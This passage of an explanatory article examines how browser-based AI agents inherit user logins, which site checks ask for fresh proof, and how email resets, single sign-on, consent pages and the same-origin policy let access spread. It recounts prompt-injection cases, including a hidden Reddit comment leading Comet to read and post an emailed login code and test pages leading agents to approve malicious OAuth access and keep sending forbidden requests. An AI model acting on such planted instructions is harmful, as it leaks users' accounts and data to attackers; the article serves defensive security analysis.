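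Even a site that ends every session may take time to do so. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* says that logging out of all sessions may take up to 30 minutes. ChatGPT's list of active sessions also leaves out some kinds of session, including connected apps and Codex's command-line tool.

How a logout affects an agent depends on how the agent got its login. If Claude Cowork's browser holds an imported copy of the shop's cookie, logging out in Chrome deletes only Chrome's copy, and the agent's copy stops working only if the shop invalidates the session. If the user signed in separately in a remote browser, the shop has a second session, which an ordinary logout in Chrome doesn't end. The user has to end it from the remote browser or, if the shop offers one, use a control that ends all sessions.

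### What remains after the task

The shop login in OpenAI's cloud browser stays active after the shoe return is done, until it expires or the user clears it. The shop therefore decides how long the agent can keep access, and it probably chose that period for customers using their own laptops.

The saved login also works across devices. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer signed in to two sites from an iPhone and could then use them through ChatGPT on a Mac. This suggests that anyone who gets into a user's ChatGPT account could also use the logins saved in its cloud browser, so a 30-minute delay in logging out an intruder could matter a good deal.

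A saved login also lets an agent work when nobody is watching. OpenAI's cloud browser can keep working after the user closes the computer, though it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. An earlier OpenAI product, since retired, also combined saved logins with unattended work. According to its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, users could set a task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly, and cookies persisted between sessions "for convenience".

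Newer ChatGPT tasks can start in response to an event rather than at a scheduled time. Since 25 August, Plus and Pro users have been able to set tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives, a Slack channel receives a message or a GitHub pull request changes, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Actions that need approval wait for the user. It is unconfirmed whether these tasks can also use logins saved in the cloud browser. If they can, a stranger who sends an email could choose when the agent runs and some of the text it reads, and the agent could then act on the user's accounts with a login from weeks earlier.

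On 29 September OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. It is hard to say when such an agent's task is over, so the advice to log out when the task is done is difficult to follow.

Users can remove saved logins. In ChatGPT, they can clear cookies for one site or all sites under Settings > Cloud browser > Browser data. The next task at a cleared site needs a new sign-in. OpenAI advised users of the retired agent to clear cookies after every sensitive session, which relies on the user remembering.

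Clearing a login doesn't remove what the agent saw while it was logged in. The retired agent worked from screenshots, which stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat. OpenAI could then take up to 90 days to delete them from its systems. For the current cloud browser, OpenAI says the user's general data-control settings govern information from the websites the browser uses.

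## Which actions make a site ask for proof again?

Many sites ask logged-in users for fresh proof of identity before a few actions they consider too risky to allow on an old login alone. This is called step-up reauthentication. For example, a customer who tries to change their password often has to type the current one first. On a site where every customer has the same permissions, step-up reauthentication is usually all that separates the actions a session allows freely from those that require something more.

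### GitHub's sudo mode

GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, names its version after `sudo`, a Unix command that runs other commands with an administrator's permissions. GitHub's *Sudo mode* gives a long list of actions that need fresh proof, and says there are others. The list includes:

- deleting the account or changing its email address
- adding an SSH key, which gives another computer access to the user's code
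- authorizing an outside application, or creating a personal access token that lets a program use the account
- viewing or changing webhooks, which report events on GitHub to another server
- inviting people to an organization or changing their roles
- changing an organization's two-factor rules, or viewing the codes for recovering a lost account

Most of these actions create a new way into the account or weaken its protection. GitHub considers certain actions sensitive because each "could allow a new person or system to access your account", according to its documentation for the version that companies run on their own servers.

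GitHub lets users confirm their identity with a password, a passkey, a security key, a code from an authenticator app or an approval in its phone app. Someone who signs in through a social login can also type a code that GitHub emails to that account, which an agent can easily read if it has the mailbox open. GitHub doesn't accept text-message codes for this purpose.

Some of these proofs would hold back an agent much better than others. A security key normally needs a touch, and the phone app needs a second device. A password only needs typing, and Shapira and colleagues point out that agents can log in through the browser's autofill without access to the stored passwords. An agent might pass a password prompt the same way, unless its vendor prevents it.

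Once the user passes the check, the session is in sudo mode, and GitHub allows further sensitive actions without asking for proof again. Sudo mode lasts two hours, and each sensitive action restarts the timer.

Some company accounts never get the prompt. Under GitHub's Enterprise Managed Users, employees log in through their employer's identity provider, and only the user who set it up sees sudo prompts, because GitHub stores no credentials for the others. GitHub also says that company servers using CAS or SAML, two systems for single sign-on, don't show the prompts. An agent in an employee's session may therefore be able to create an access token without proving the employee's identity again, if the employee's role allows it. GitHub is previewing a fix called Proof of Presence, which sends the employee back to the identity provider before a protected action. The preview supports only Microsoft's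 Entra ID.

### Google's checks and its shop

Google's *Verify it's you when you complete a sensitive action* has a similar list for personal accounts. Users must verify their identity to change the password, view saved passwords, turn on two-step verification, download their data or view their saved activity. In Gmail, Google may also ask for verification when someone adds a forwarding address, creates a sensitive filter or turns on IMAP, which lets other mail programs read the mailbox. Berkeley Lab's *Google recently implemented an identity verification requirement for actions it deems sensitive* adds appointing a Gmail delegate, someone who can use the mailbox on the owner's behalf.

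Google requires proof from a device or security key that has been registered to the account for at least seven days, so an intruder can't add a new phone and approve the request with it. If the user can't provide this proof, Google may block the sensitive action for seven days, after which the user can proceed without the proof. The rest of the account works normally during the block.

Google may also ask for verification when someone buys a phone or a smart-home device from its store. Customers who can't verify can sometimes use guest checkout instead, so the verification seems to protect the account and its saved details more than it restricts shopping.

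Published lists of these actions are hard to find for other large shops. In ordinary experience, some shops ask for the card details again when an order goes to a new address, while an order to a saved address with a saved card usually goes through without that check.

### What the checks leave open

The table compares these services with a typical shop, a European bank and Silverstripe, a system that organizations use to edit their websites.

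| Service | Actions that need fresh proof | Actions that usually don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | Changing the email address, adding an SSH key, creating an access token | Reading private code, changing it, posting comments |
| Google account | Changing the password, viewing saved passwords, downloading all data | Reading and sending email, sharing files, deleting messages |
| Google Store | Buying a device, in some cases | Reading past orders |
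| Typical shop | Changing the password, sometimes using a new address | Reading past orders, ordering to a saved address |
| European bank | Making most online payments | Reading the balance and past payments after login |
| Silverstripe | Editing protected records | Reading those records |

The last column is based mainly on ordinary use and on which actions the services leave off their lists. Any of these services may still ask for proof again if a user's behaviour looks unusual.

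Some actions that may make Google ask for proof closely resemble actions that don't. It may ask before Gmail forwards all new mail to another address, but an agent can forward messages one at a time without that check. It asks before a user downloads the whole account, but not before the user opens an email. Silverstripe's *Sudo mode* explains that users need a password to change protected records but not to read them, "to balance usability with security".

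This makes sense if the threat is a thief who wants to keep the account. Google says its checks limit the damage a hacker could do after getting someone's login details. *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (2023) gives a similar reason for requiring the old password. Without that requirement, someone with a stolen session cookie or access to a session left open on a shared computer could set a new password.

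An agent doesn't need to take over the account, because the user has already let it in. Its errands are ordinary reading, writing and ordering, which sites allow without asking for proof again. If a planted instruction misleads the agent, most of the likely harm also comes from actions that sites leave unchecked, such as sending private emails to a stranger. The checks could still stop a misled agent from giving an attacker lasting access, but they do very little about misuse that looks like normal use.

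### How a server asks for a newer login

To run such a check, a site needs to know when the user last proved their identity. It can store that time in the session record, next to the account number. The shoe shop's rule for a sensitive action then has an extra condition:

```
allowed = rule(account(cookie), action, object)
          and now - last_proof(session) <= max_age(action)
```

The shop leaves out the second line for ordinary pages. It can also record how the user logged in, then require a security key for some actions and accept a password for others.

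Programs that use an API need a standard way to learn that a login is too old. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, supply one, also known as RFC 9470. Their example is a shop's API that wants a stronger login when a purchase exceeds some threshold. Suppose that the customer has given an application a token that allows purchases, and the application tries to buy an expensive pair of boots:

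1. The application sends the purchase request with its token.
2. The API finds that the login behind the token is too old and refuses the request. Its reply gives the maximum age it will accept.
3. The application sends the customer's browser to the login service, and passes on that requirement.
4. The customer logs in again, and the login service issues a new token.
5. The application repeats the request with the new token, and the API accepts it.

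The refusal in step 2 could look like this, with a limit of 300 seconds:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer max_age="300",
                  error="insufficient_user_authentication"
```

A second parameter, `acr_values`, lists the kinds of login the API will accept, in order of preference. An API can use either parameter or both.

The new token carries the login time in a field named `auth_time`, or lets the API look it up. Bertocci and Campbell's sample token has an `auth_time` of 1646340198 and expires at 1646343000, both in seconds since the start of 1970, so it expires almost 47 minutes after the login. An API with a five-minute limit would accept it for a sensitive purchase only in the first five minutes after the login, but would accept it for ordinary requests until it expires.

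Renewing a token doesn't change its `auth_time`. An application can keep its access through regular use, as an agent can with a sliding session, but it can't make an old login look recent. However, the check covers only the time and method of the login. A customer who logs in again to buy boots also passes the check for any other purchase in the next five minutes.

### An open window covers the whole browser

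Browser sessions have the same weakness, often for longer periods. Suppose a developer adds an SSH key on GitHub at 10:00 and confirms it with a password. Sudo mode now lasts until 12:00. At 10:20 the developer asks an agent in the same browser to summarize some bug reports, and a planted instruction in one of them leads the agent to create a personal access token.

GitHub would normally require fresh proof before creating the token. Because the session is in sudo mode, GitHub creates it without asking, and the timer restarts and runs until 12:20. The developer entered the password to add a key, but GitHub applies that proof to every protected action in the session. Whoever gets the token may be able to use it long after the agent has finished. The sudo check wouldn't prevent this, though the agent's own safeguards might.

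Each sensitive action restarts the timer, so an agent that performed one every hour could apparently keep the window open until the session ended. Silverstripe instead sets a maximum lifetime, after which sudo mode ends even if the user keeps working or the page keeps refreshing in the background. The site's developers choose the length, and an example in the documentation uses 25 minutes.

Users might want to exit GitHub's "sudo" mode before they start an agent. When sos4nt asked on GitHub's forum how to do this (*How to exit "sudo" mode?*), they were told there was no way. The exchange is several years old, so GitHub may have added a control since.

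Applications that use tokens can avoid much of this. Bertocci and Campbell suggest that an application may do better to keep its old token for routine requests and use the one issued after the user logs in again only where the API requires it. But a browser normally sends the same session cookie for the user's clicks and the agent's, so GitHub can't give sudo mode to only one of them. Running the agent in a separate browser with its own login would help, because a password typed in the user's browser doesn't put the agent's session into sudo mode.

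### Approving one payment

European payment law requires banks and other payment companies to apply strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment. This means asking for at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a registered phone. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that for remote payments, the proof must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. The law calls this dynamic linking.

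Under Article 5 of *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the payer must know the amount and the payee. The payer's approval then produces an authentication code specific to both. The payment company may accept the code only for that amount and payee, and a change to either invalidates it. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) do not require a particular technology, so a bank may use one-time passwords, digital signatures or another cryptographic method.

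When an agent tries to pay a shoe shop 80 euros, the bank might ask the customer to approve that amount and that recipient on their phone. A misled agent couldn't use the approval to pay 160 euros or to pay someone else. It could still order the wrong shoes for 80 euros, or have them sent to another address, because the approval doesn't cover what the shop will deliver or where.

Businesses can approve several payments together, and the code must then be specific to the total and to the payees. According to a question submitted to the EBA, one batch might contain thousands of account numbers. Nobody is likely to read them all, so the code can be correctly linked to payees that the payer has barely looked at.

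The regulation exempts some payments, including many of 30 euros or less, so an agent may be able to make small purchases without approval. The EU is replacing the directive behind these rules, but The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that most of the new provisions will not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

### How many sites ask, and whether they should ask more

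The best available figures are for password changes. Krause and colleagues found that 80 of 96 large websites required the current password before accepting a new one, and 11 of the 96 made users verify their identity before opening the form. These groups may overlap, so between 5 and 16 sites required neither. On those sites, an agent could change the password with only the session. The researchers received an email or text message about the change from 62 of the 96 sites, so on many of the others the owner might not hear of it.

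A password change is among the actions sites are most likely to protect, so the share of sites that ask for proof again before a purchase or sharing a file is probably much lower. Research on logins usually doesn't cover this. In *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter studied 50 major websites in six industries in 2024, including shops and financial services, but deliberately left out what users can do without logging in again.

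Sites could ask for proof more often, but people who see many prompts may start approving them without reading them. Attackers already exploit this by sending repeated login requests to a victim's phone, hoping the victim will eventually accept one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested whether an agent could wear down its owner in the same way. Floods of requests succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time, even against the paper's own system for limiting them. However, the approver was simulated, so the figures don't measure how often real people would give in.

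The content of a prompt may matter as much as the number of prompts. Using the European payment rule as a model, Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval should show exactly what the agent is about to do, in text that comes from trusted software rather than the agent. They tested this with 15 language models as automated approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of attacks when given the agent's description and 98 per cent when given the trusted one. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. People may not read as carefully as the models did, but a prompt with an amount and a payee at least gives them something to check, unlike a password request, which doesn't show what will happen next.

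This kind of approval suits payments, which most people make only a few times a day, but it would suit email poorly, because an agent that answers forty messages would need forty approvals.

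## How far does one login reach into other accounts?

An agent that handles a user's email can often get into the user's other accounts, because other sites send password reset links and login codes to that mailbox. Single sign-on has a similar effect, since a login at one identity provider can open many other sites. An agent can also click "approve" on a consent page, giving an outside application access to the user's account that can last after the browser session ends.

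### Resetting a password from the inbox

Suppose that a user asks an agent to sort their email in a browser that is logged in to the mailbox but not to the shoe shop. If a planted instruction misled the agent, it could still get into the shop account:

1. The agent opens the shop's "Forgot your password?" page and enters the user's email address.
2. The shop generates a long random string, stores it next to the customer's account number with an expiry time, and emails a link that contains it.
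3. The agent opens the email and follows the link.
4. The shop finds the string in its records and accepts a new password.
5. The agent logs in with that password, and the shop sends the browser an ordinary session cookie.

The reset link is a bearer token, so it works for anyone who can read the email. Sites can't require the current password for a reset, because resets exist for people who have forgotten it. Some sites also let customers log in with an emailed code, so the agent doesn't need to reset the password.

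Li, Wang and Sun, in *Email as a Master Key* (2018), examined the 500 websites with the most traffic and found 239 where they could open an account and recover it. On 213 of these (89 per cent), access to the registered email address was enough to reset the password.

A new password doesn't always get an intruder in. On 12 of the 213 sites, the intruder would also have needed a username that the emails didn't reveal. To find sites that checked for unusual logins, the researchers logged in from one computer every day for a week, then came back three weeks later posing as a user in another country with a different browser. This ruled out seven more sites and left 194 (81 per cent) where access to the mailbox alone was enough to get in.

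The 201 sites that remained before the last test may be the better figure for an agent in the user's own browser, because the computer and location would look normal. Access to the mailbox was not enough to get into any of the financial sites in the sample, but there were only six of them because the researchers couldn't open accounts at most online banks.

The results were similar in 2024. Wang and colleagues found that 49 of the 50 sites they studied let users log in with a single factor, and that email access was enough to get into 44 of those 49. Eight of the 44 accepted an emailed code or link as a login, and the other 36 allowed entry through a password reset.

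Two-factor login helps less than one might expect. Of the 33 sites that offered it, 18 still let users reset the password with email alone after they had turned it on. An intruder would then need the second factor to log in, but 12 of the 33 accepted an emailed code for that too. On a site that does both, the mailbox supplies everything:

```
inbox                      ->  new password
inbox                      ->  emailed code
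password and emailed code  ->  account

therefore: inbox           ->  account
```

Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Amft and colleagues, who simulated lockouts on 71 live accounts at sites with two-factor or multi-factor login. Amft and colleagues recovered 52 per cent of the accounts using only the registered email address.

Li and colleagues proposed that sites mark their recovery emails with a special header, and that email providers withhold the contents until the user passes a second check, such as a code sent to their phone. Other emails would open as usual. They estimated that recovery messages make up about 0.4 per cent of email, so users would rarely see the extra check. With this check in place, an agent could sort the mailbox but not read reset links. It is unconfirmed whether any large email provider has adopted the proposal.

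### Comet and the emailed login code

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described in *Agentic Browser Security* how they had led Perplexity's Comet to an emailed login code. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent.

In their demonstration, a user who was signed in to Gmail opened a Reddit post and asked Comet to summarize it. One of the comments contained hidden instructions. Without any further input from the user, the agent:

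1. found the user's email address on their Perplexity account page
2. started a new Perplexity login with that address, so that Perplexity emailed a one-time code
3. opened Gmail and read the code
4. posted the address and the code in a reply on Reddit.

The attacker could then use the code to take over the user's Perplexity account.

Brave reported the problem on 25 July, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. Brave found the fix incomplete on 28 July. A test on 13 August suggested the problem was gone, and Brave published its account a week later. After further tests, Brave added that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. According to Particle News' *Brave Says Perplexity's Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*, Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data. Whether and when Perplexity completely closed this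 route is unconfirmed.

Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers keep agent sessions separate from ordinary browsing and ask the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later post about the same work, credits OpenAI with adopting several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. A confirmation prompt before the Reddit reply could have kept the code private if the user had read what the agent was about to post.

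### Single sign-on with one click or none

With single sign-on, an agent may not need the inbox at all. Many sites use OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues (2018), in *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?*, explain its usual sequence, which would work like this at the shoe shop:

1. The agent clicks the shop's button for signing in through the identity provider.
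2. The shop redirects the browser to the provider. The address identifies the shop, lists the information it wants and gives an address for the reply.
3. The browser follows the redirect and attaches the provider's session cookie. If the session is live and the user has approved the shop before, the provider may not show a page at all.
4. The provider redirects the browser back to the shop with a one-time code in the address.
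5. The shop's server sends the code directly to the provider's server and receives a token that identifies the user.
6. The shop sets its own session cookie.

The redirect in step 2 could look like this, with line breaks added:

```
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: https://login.example/authorize
          ?client_id=shoe-shop
          &response_type=code
          &scope=openid%20email
          &redirect_uri=https://shop.example/callback
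          &state=f81c07
```

And the one in step 4:

```
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: https://shop.example/callback?code=Qx7bT29m&state=f81c07
```

The `state` value helps the shop check that the reply belongs to a login it started. The agent only has to click once, and the shop's page then shows the customer's name. Being logged out of the shop therefore does little to keep an agent out if the browser is logged in to the identity provider. This is probably why Anthropic labels sign-in providers when Claude Cowork offers to import cookies.

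A site can also start the sequence automatically when a page loads. OpenID Connect has a setting for this, `prompt=none`, which stops the provider from showing the user anything. If the provider doesn't need to ask for a password or consent, the user is logged in without a click. Otherwise, the provider returns an error, and the site can continue as normal.

*SSO-Monitor* (Westers, Wich and colleagues, 2023) automatically searched 10,000 popular websites and found 1,632 that accepted a login from Apple, Facebook or Google. In 200 cases, the site and the provider exchanged information about the user without the user knowing. An agent could start a session on such a site just by opening a page, without being asked to.

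To test how far a single login could reach, Ghasemisharif and colleagues created accounts on 95 websites and phone apps that accepted Facebook logins. They then tried to get into those accounts as a thief would, using only a stolen Facebook session cookie. Just two of the 95 services consistently asked for the Facebook password again. On Uber, the researchers could read the details of past rides and follow a trip as it happened, and they tipped the driver. The travel site Kayak showed them bookings but required the Facebook password before showing payment details.

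An agent in a browser that is logged in to Facebook can use the same cookie, so it would have had the same access. The results are from 2018 or earlier, and individual services may well have changed since. The standard still lets a site ask the provider to make the user log in again, as the two exceptions did.

Logins can also form chains, because 52 per cent of the identity providers in the study accepted logins from other providers. A Facebook account could give access to accounts at 7,287 of the 100,000 most popular websites directly, and at another 226 through an intermediate account. For example, it might give access to a Bitbucket account, which could then give access to a GitLab account. These figures are upper limits for any one person, because the person would need to have linked the accounts or to use sites that link them automatically.

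Because the shop sets its own cookie in step 6, its session doesn't end when the user logs out of the identity provider. Of the 95 services, 85 gave users no way to end other active sessions. On 71, the researchers found nothing a user could do to lock the intruder out. They proposed "single sign-off", in which the provider would notify every linked site, and each site would then end all of the user's sessions. Without something like it, a user who signs in to an identity provider in a remote browser and later clears only the provider's cookie may leave behind a session at every site the agent opened.

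### One click on a consent page

An application uses a consent page to request access to a user's account. The page looks much like part of a single sign-on login, which instead gives the application proof of the user's identity. If the user clicks "Approve", the service gives the application an OAuth token with the scopes listed on the page.

The application can then use the account from its own server, without the user's browser. Logging out or clearing cookies doesn't normally cancel this access. The user has to remove the application in the account's settings, which they are unlikely to do if they don't know it is there.

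Criminals already exploit this by luring people to a genuine consent page for a malicious application. Hossen tested whether an agent would click the consent button on such a page. The agent used browser-use, an open-source framework, with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, and received pages as text, without screenshots. In June 2026, he ran it in two scenarios, using made-up websites on his own computer.

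In the first case, the user asked the agent only to summarize a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that the export was blocked until somebody cleared an access review, and told the reader to choose the positive option. A link led to a consent page on another site, where an outside application requested access to the user's billing workspace. In the second case, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The guide supplied the address for a webhook that would send the account's billing events to an outside server.

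The agent followed the note's instructions in every run without a defence, approving the application in all 53 runs and registering the webhook in all 20. In 92 runs with a harmless note, it never tried to do either.

Hossen then tried two defences. One was a written policy in the agent's instructions that only the user's task could authorize an approval and that page text was untrusted. The other was a check at the service. Before each run, the service received a list of what the task authorized, such as a particular application and account, and refused anything else.

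| Defence | Unauthorized actions completed | Actions the user had asked for completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73 of 73 | 19 of 19 |
| Written policy, neutral pages | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Written policy, labelled pages | 1 of 10 | Not given |
| Check at the service | 0 of 70 | 73 of 73 |

Hossen tested the written policy only with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the consent page. The policy worked much better on pages that used the words "OAuth consent" and marked the note as untrusted in their code, but a real attacker wouldn't supply such labels. The result on neutral pages comes from only ten runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

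A consent page that asked the reader to review the details before approving made no difference. A less direct note in small print worked in 4 of 10 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 on GPT-5.4, an older model. When the user's task named one workspace and the page requested another, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong one in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch and refused in all eight.

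The test made a perfect score easy for the check at the service. The attack tasks authorized nothing, so the service refused every approval, and the agent had no other way to complete the action. It is more informative that legitimate approvals still went through and that the agent kept trying, sending 103 forbidden requests in 70 runs. In 49 of the 53 consent runs with the check in place, the agent's final answer also told the user to approve the access review as a next step. A user who followed that advice would let the attacker in despite the check.

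Using the check on a real website would be difficult. The service has to be able to identify sessions operated by an agent, and it has to receive the user's task through a channel that web pages can't influence. Hossen's program for turning tasks into permissions handled only two fixed forms of request, and a program that handled ordinary language would make mistakes. His test sites also had no login step and never asked users to prove their identity again, whereas GitHub normally does so before a user authorizes an application.

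The experiment shows that a click on a consent page isn't good evidence that the account's owner wanted to give access. It covers two notes and two main models, so it doesn't measure how often agents would approve such requests in general.

### Five accounts as a graph

To see how these routes combine, imagine a user with five accounts: an inbox, a shop, a bank, a social network and a ticket site. The shop, the bank and the social network reset passwords by email. The ticket site has no passwords of its own and accepts only the social network's login. In the graph below, an arrow means that someone with a session in the first account can open the second:

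```
inbox           --- reset link ------>  shop
inbox           --- reset link ------>  bank
inbox           --- reset link ------>  social network
social network  --- single sign-on -->  ticket site
```

An agent that starts with one account could reach every account the arrows lead to, directly or through other accounts. From the inbox, the first step leads to the shop, the bank and the social network, and the second leads to the ticket site, so an agent that starts with only the inbox can reach all five accounts. No arrow leaves the shop, so an agent that starts with only that account can't reach any of the others.

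Now suppose the bank requires approval in a phone app before it resets a password. Someone with access only to the inbox can no longer get into the bank account, so the arrow from the inbox to the bank disappears. The user then adds a security key to the social network, which now requires a touch of the key for every new login or reset. This removes the arrow from the inbox to the social network, so the ticket site can no longer be reached from the inbox either.

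| Starting account | No second factors | Phone approval at the bank | Security key at the social network too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inbox | All five | All except the bank | Inbox and shop |
| Shop | Shop | Shop | Shop |
| Social network | Social network and ticket site | The same | The same |

With two second factors in place, an agent with access to the inbox can reach two accounts instead of five. The key protects the ticket site only from an agent that isn't already logged in to the social network. To remove the last arrow, the ticket site would have to make the social network require the key at every login.

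The second factor also has to be out of the agent's reach. A code sent to the same inbox doesn't stop the agent from getting into another account, and neither does a text message that appears in a browser tab. A second factor on the inbox makes it harder for a stranger to log in, but it doesn't stop an agent that starts with the inbox open.

The table covers an agent that starts with one login. In the user's own browser, the agent may start with several, and it can reach every account that any of them opens. If the user is already logged in to the social network in that browser, the agent can use both that account and the ticket site from the start, whatever the network requires for a new login.

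A consent page can give an outsider the same reach. If a misled agent approves an application's request to read the user's email, the application can request a password reset link from the shop and read it. It can do this from its own server, weeks after the user has closed the browser. An application with permission to read only the calendar couldn't, because the shop sends those links by email.

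## Why do the barriers between websites not hold an agent?

Password-reset emails and single sign-on connect accounts on purpose, but browsers otherwise keep websites apart. They do this mainly through the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin from reading pages of another. This is why people can open an unfamiliar website without first closing their mailbox. But the policy restricts scripts, and an agent reads and clicks as a person does, so it can carry text and instructions from one site to another without breaking any rule the browser enforces.

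### Two open tabs

An origin is a combination of scheme, host and port. `https://mail.example/inbox` and `https://mail.example/settings` share an origin. `http://mail.example` has a different origin because its scheme differs, as does `https://www.mail.example` because its host differs.

Suppose that a user is logged in to a mailbox at `https://mail.example` in one tab and opens a hostile page at `https://prizes.example` in another. The hostile page can include a script, a program that the browser runs when it loads the page. The browser limits what this script can do to the mailbox:

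| What the script tries | What the browser does |
| --- | --- |
| Submit a form to the mail site | Sends it, but doesn't let the script read the page that comes back |
| Request the inbox and read the reply | May send the request, but withholds the reply |
| Read the page in the mailbox tab | Refuses |
| Read the mail site's cookies | Refuses |

The browser lets the script send requests to other sites because the web depends on such requests. Pages have always linked to other sites and shown pictures from them, and a shop may use a form to pass its customers to a payment company. Reading the replies is more dangerous because of ambient authority. If the browser attached the mailbox cookie to the script's request and then let the script read the reply, any page the user visited could collect their email. A site can name other origins that may read its replies, but a mail site has no reason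 to name `prizes.example`.

The policy dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. It has let people visit untrusted sites fairly safely for most of the web's history.

### Forged requests

A hostile page can do harm without reading anything. Suppose the mail site has a settings form for forwarding all new mail to another address. The hostile page could contain a hidden copy of that form, already filled in, and a script that submits it. On a site with no defences, the browser would send this:

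```
POST /settings/forwarding HTTP/1.1
Host: mail.example
Origin: https://prizes.example
Cookie: SID=7be20c5519fa3d84

forward_to=stranger@elsewhere.example
```

This is cross-site request forgery. The script can't read the reply, but the mail site has already changed the setting, because the request carried a valid cookie and the site didn't check which page had started it.

Sites have two main defences. The first is an anti-forgery token, a random value that the mail site stores with the session and puts in a hidden field of its own forms. The mail site rejects any submission without the right value. The hostile page can't include the value, because the same-origin policy stops its script from reading the mail site's forms.

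The second is the SameSite attribute of the cookie. With `SameSite=Strict`, the browser leaves the cookie out of every request that another site starts. With `SameSite=Lax`, it makes an exception when the user follows an ordinary link, so that somebody who clicks a link to the mailbox doesn't arrive logged out. Chrome treats cookies without the attribute as Lax. In both cases the forged request would arrive without the cookie, and the mail site would treat it as coming from a stranger. (A "site" here is broader than an origin, and usually includes all the subdomains of one registered name.)

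Both defences detect requests that began on the wrong page. They rely on the assumption that a request from the mail site's own page reflects what the user wants, because the only untrusted parties are other sites' scripts, which can't operate the mail site's pages.

### The agent starts from the right page

Now suppose that the user asks an agent to summarize the prize page, and that text on the page misleads it into changing the forwarding address. The agent opens the mail site's settings, types the address into the real form and clicks "Save". The browser sends this:

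```
POST /settings/forwarding HTTP/1.1
Host: mail.example
Origin: https://mail.example
Cookie: SID=7be20c5519fa3d84

forward_to=stranger@elsewhere.example&csrf_token=c41e90b7
```

The token is valid because the mail site put it in the form that the agent filled in. The browser attaches the cookie, even a Strict one, because the request began on the mail site. The Origin header, which the browser adds to show where a request came from, is also correct. If the agent had reached the mailbox through a link on the prize page, the browser would have withheld a Strict cookie from the first page request but sent it with the next click.

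The mail site could still ask for the password again before changing this setting, as some do. But its forgery defences would let the change through because they can't detect that `prizes.example` prompted it. In Hossen's consent-page experiment, a note on one origin likewise led the agent to approve access on another without any script crossing between them.

Information can also travel in the other direction, from the mailbox to the hostile page. Browsers have always let users move data between origins by hand, for example by copying an order number from an email into a shop's form. The same-origin policy doesn't apply to these transfers, because a person chooses to make them. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from the automated transfers that the policy was designed to control. An agent automates these manual transfers, and the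 browser treats the agent's reading and typing much as it treats the user's, although the user may not know that a transfer is taking place.

### Seven browsers compared

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how far seven products let their agents cross between origins. They ran the tests by hand on a Mac in late January and early February 2026, and tried ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode.

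They asked three groups of questions. The first covered what an agent reads, including other tabs, hidden text on a page, and iframes, which are pages embedded in other pages. The second covered whether it reads what the user has typed, and whether it types or runs code itself. The third covered what it remembers from one tab to the next.

The researchers' test pages described the tastes of an imaginary Alice. One page said that she liked cats, and an iframe from a different domain said that she liked horses. If an agent on the first page answered that Alice liked cats and horses, it had read across origins. The researchers counted an agent as able to do this if it succeeded once, and they repeated failed requests at least three times in new chats.

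| Product | Reads an iframe from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
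| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

To steal data across origins, an agent must be able to read from one site and write to another. Four products could do both in a single mode: Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Edge could read other sites' tabs freely but couldn't type into a page. All seven products could see pages as the logged-in user saw them, though Atlas in Agent Mode first needed a setting that let it use the user's logins.

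Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, could also run its own JavaScript in a page, including in iframes from other origins.

A "no" in the table may mean that the model never received the iframe's text, or that it received the text and left it out. Firefox sent its chatbot just the outer page's text, and only when the user pressed a "Summarize page" button, so no hostile instruction could make the chatbot reveal what was in the iframe. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included iframe text in early trials and later stopped. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that the model had learned to leave it out, and a clever enough instruction might undo that. In several other cases, they couldn't tell which explanation applied.

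Information also crossed between websites through the agents' memory, though more slowly. Atlas, Chrome with Gemini and Comet all used earlier chats in later answers, and near the end of the experiments Comet listed seven animals it had gathered from different pages. A phishing page could exploit this by giving a false telephone number for the user's bank. The agent might store the number and offer it weeks later as the real one, without following any instruction from the page. The researchers describe this attack as a possibility and didn't test it.

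### The attack on Atlas

The researchers carried out a complete theft between origins only on Atlas in Agent Mode, using their own test pages. It went as follows:

1. The user opened the attacker's page, which contained an iframe from another origin.
2. The user asked Atlas to summarize the page.
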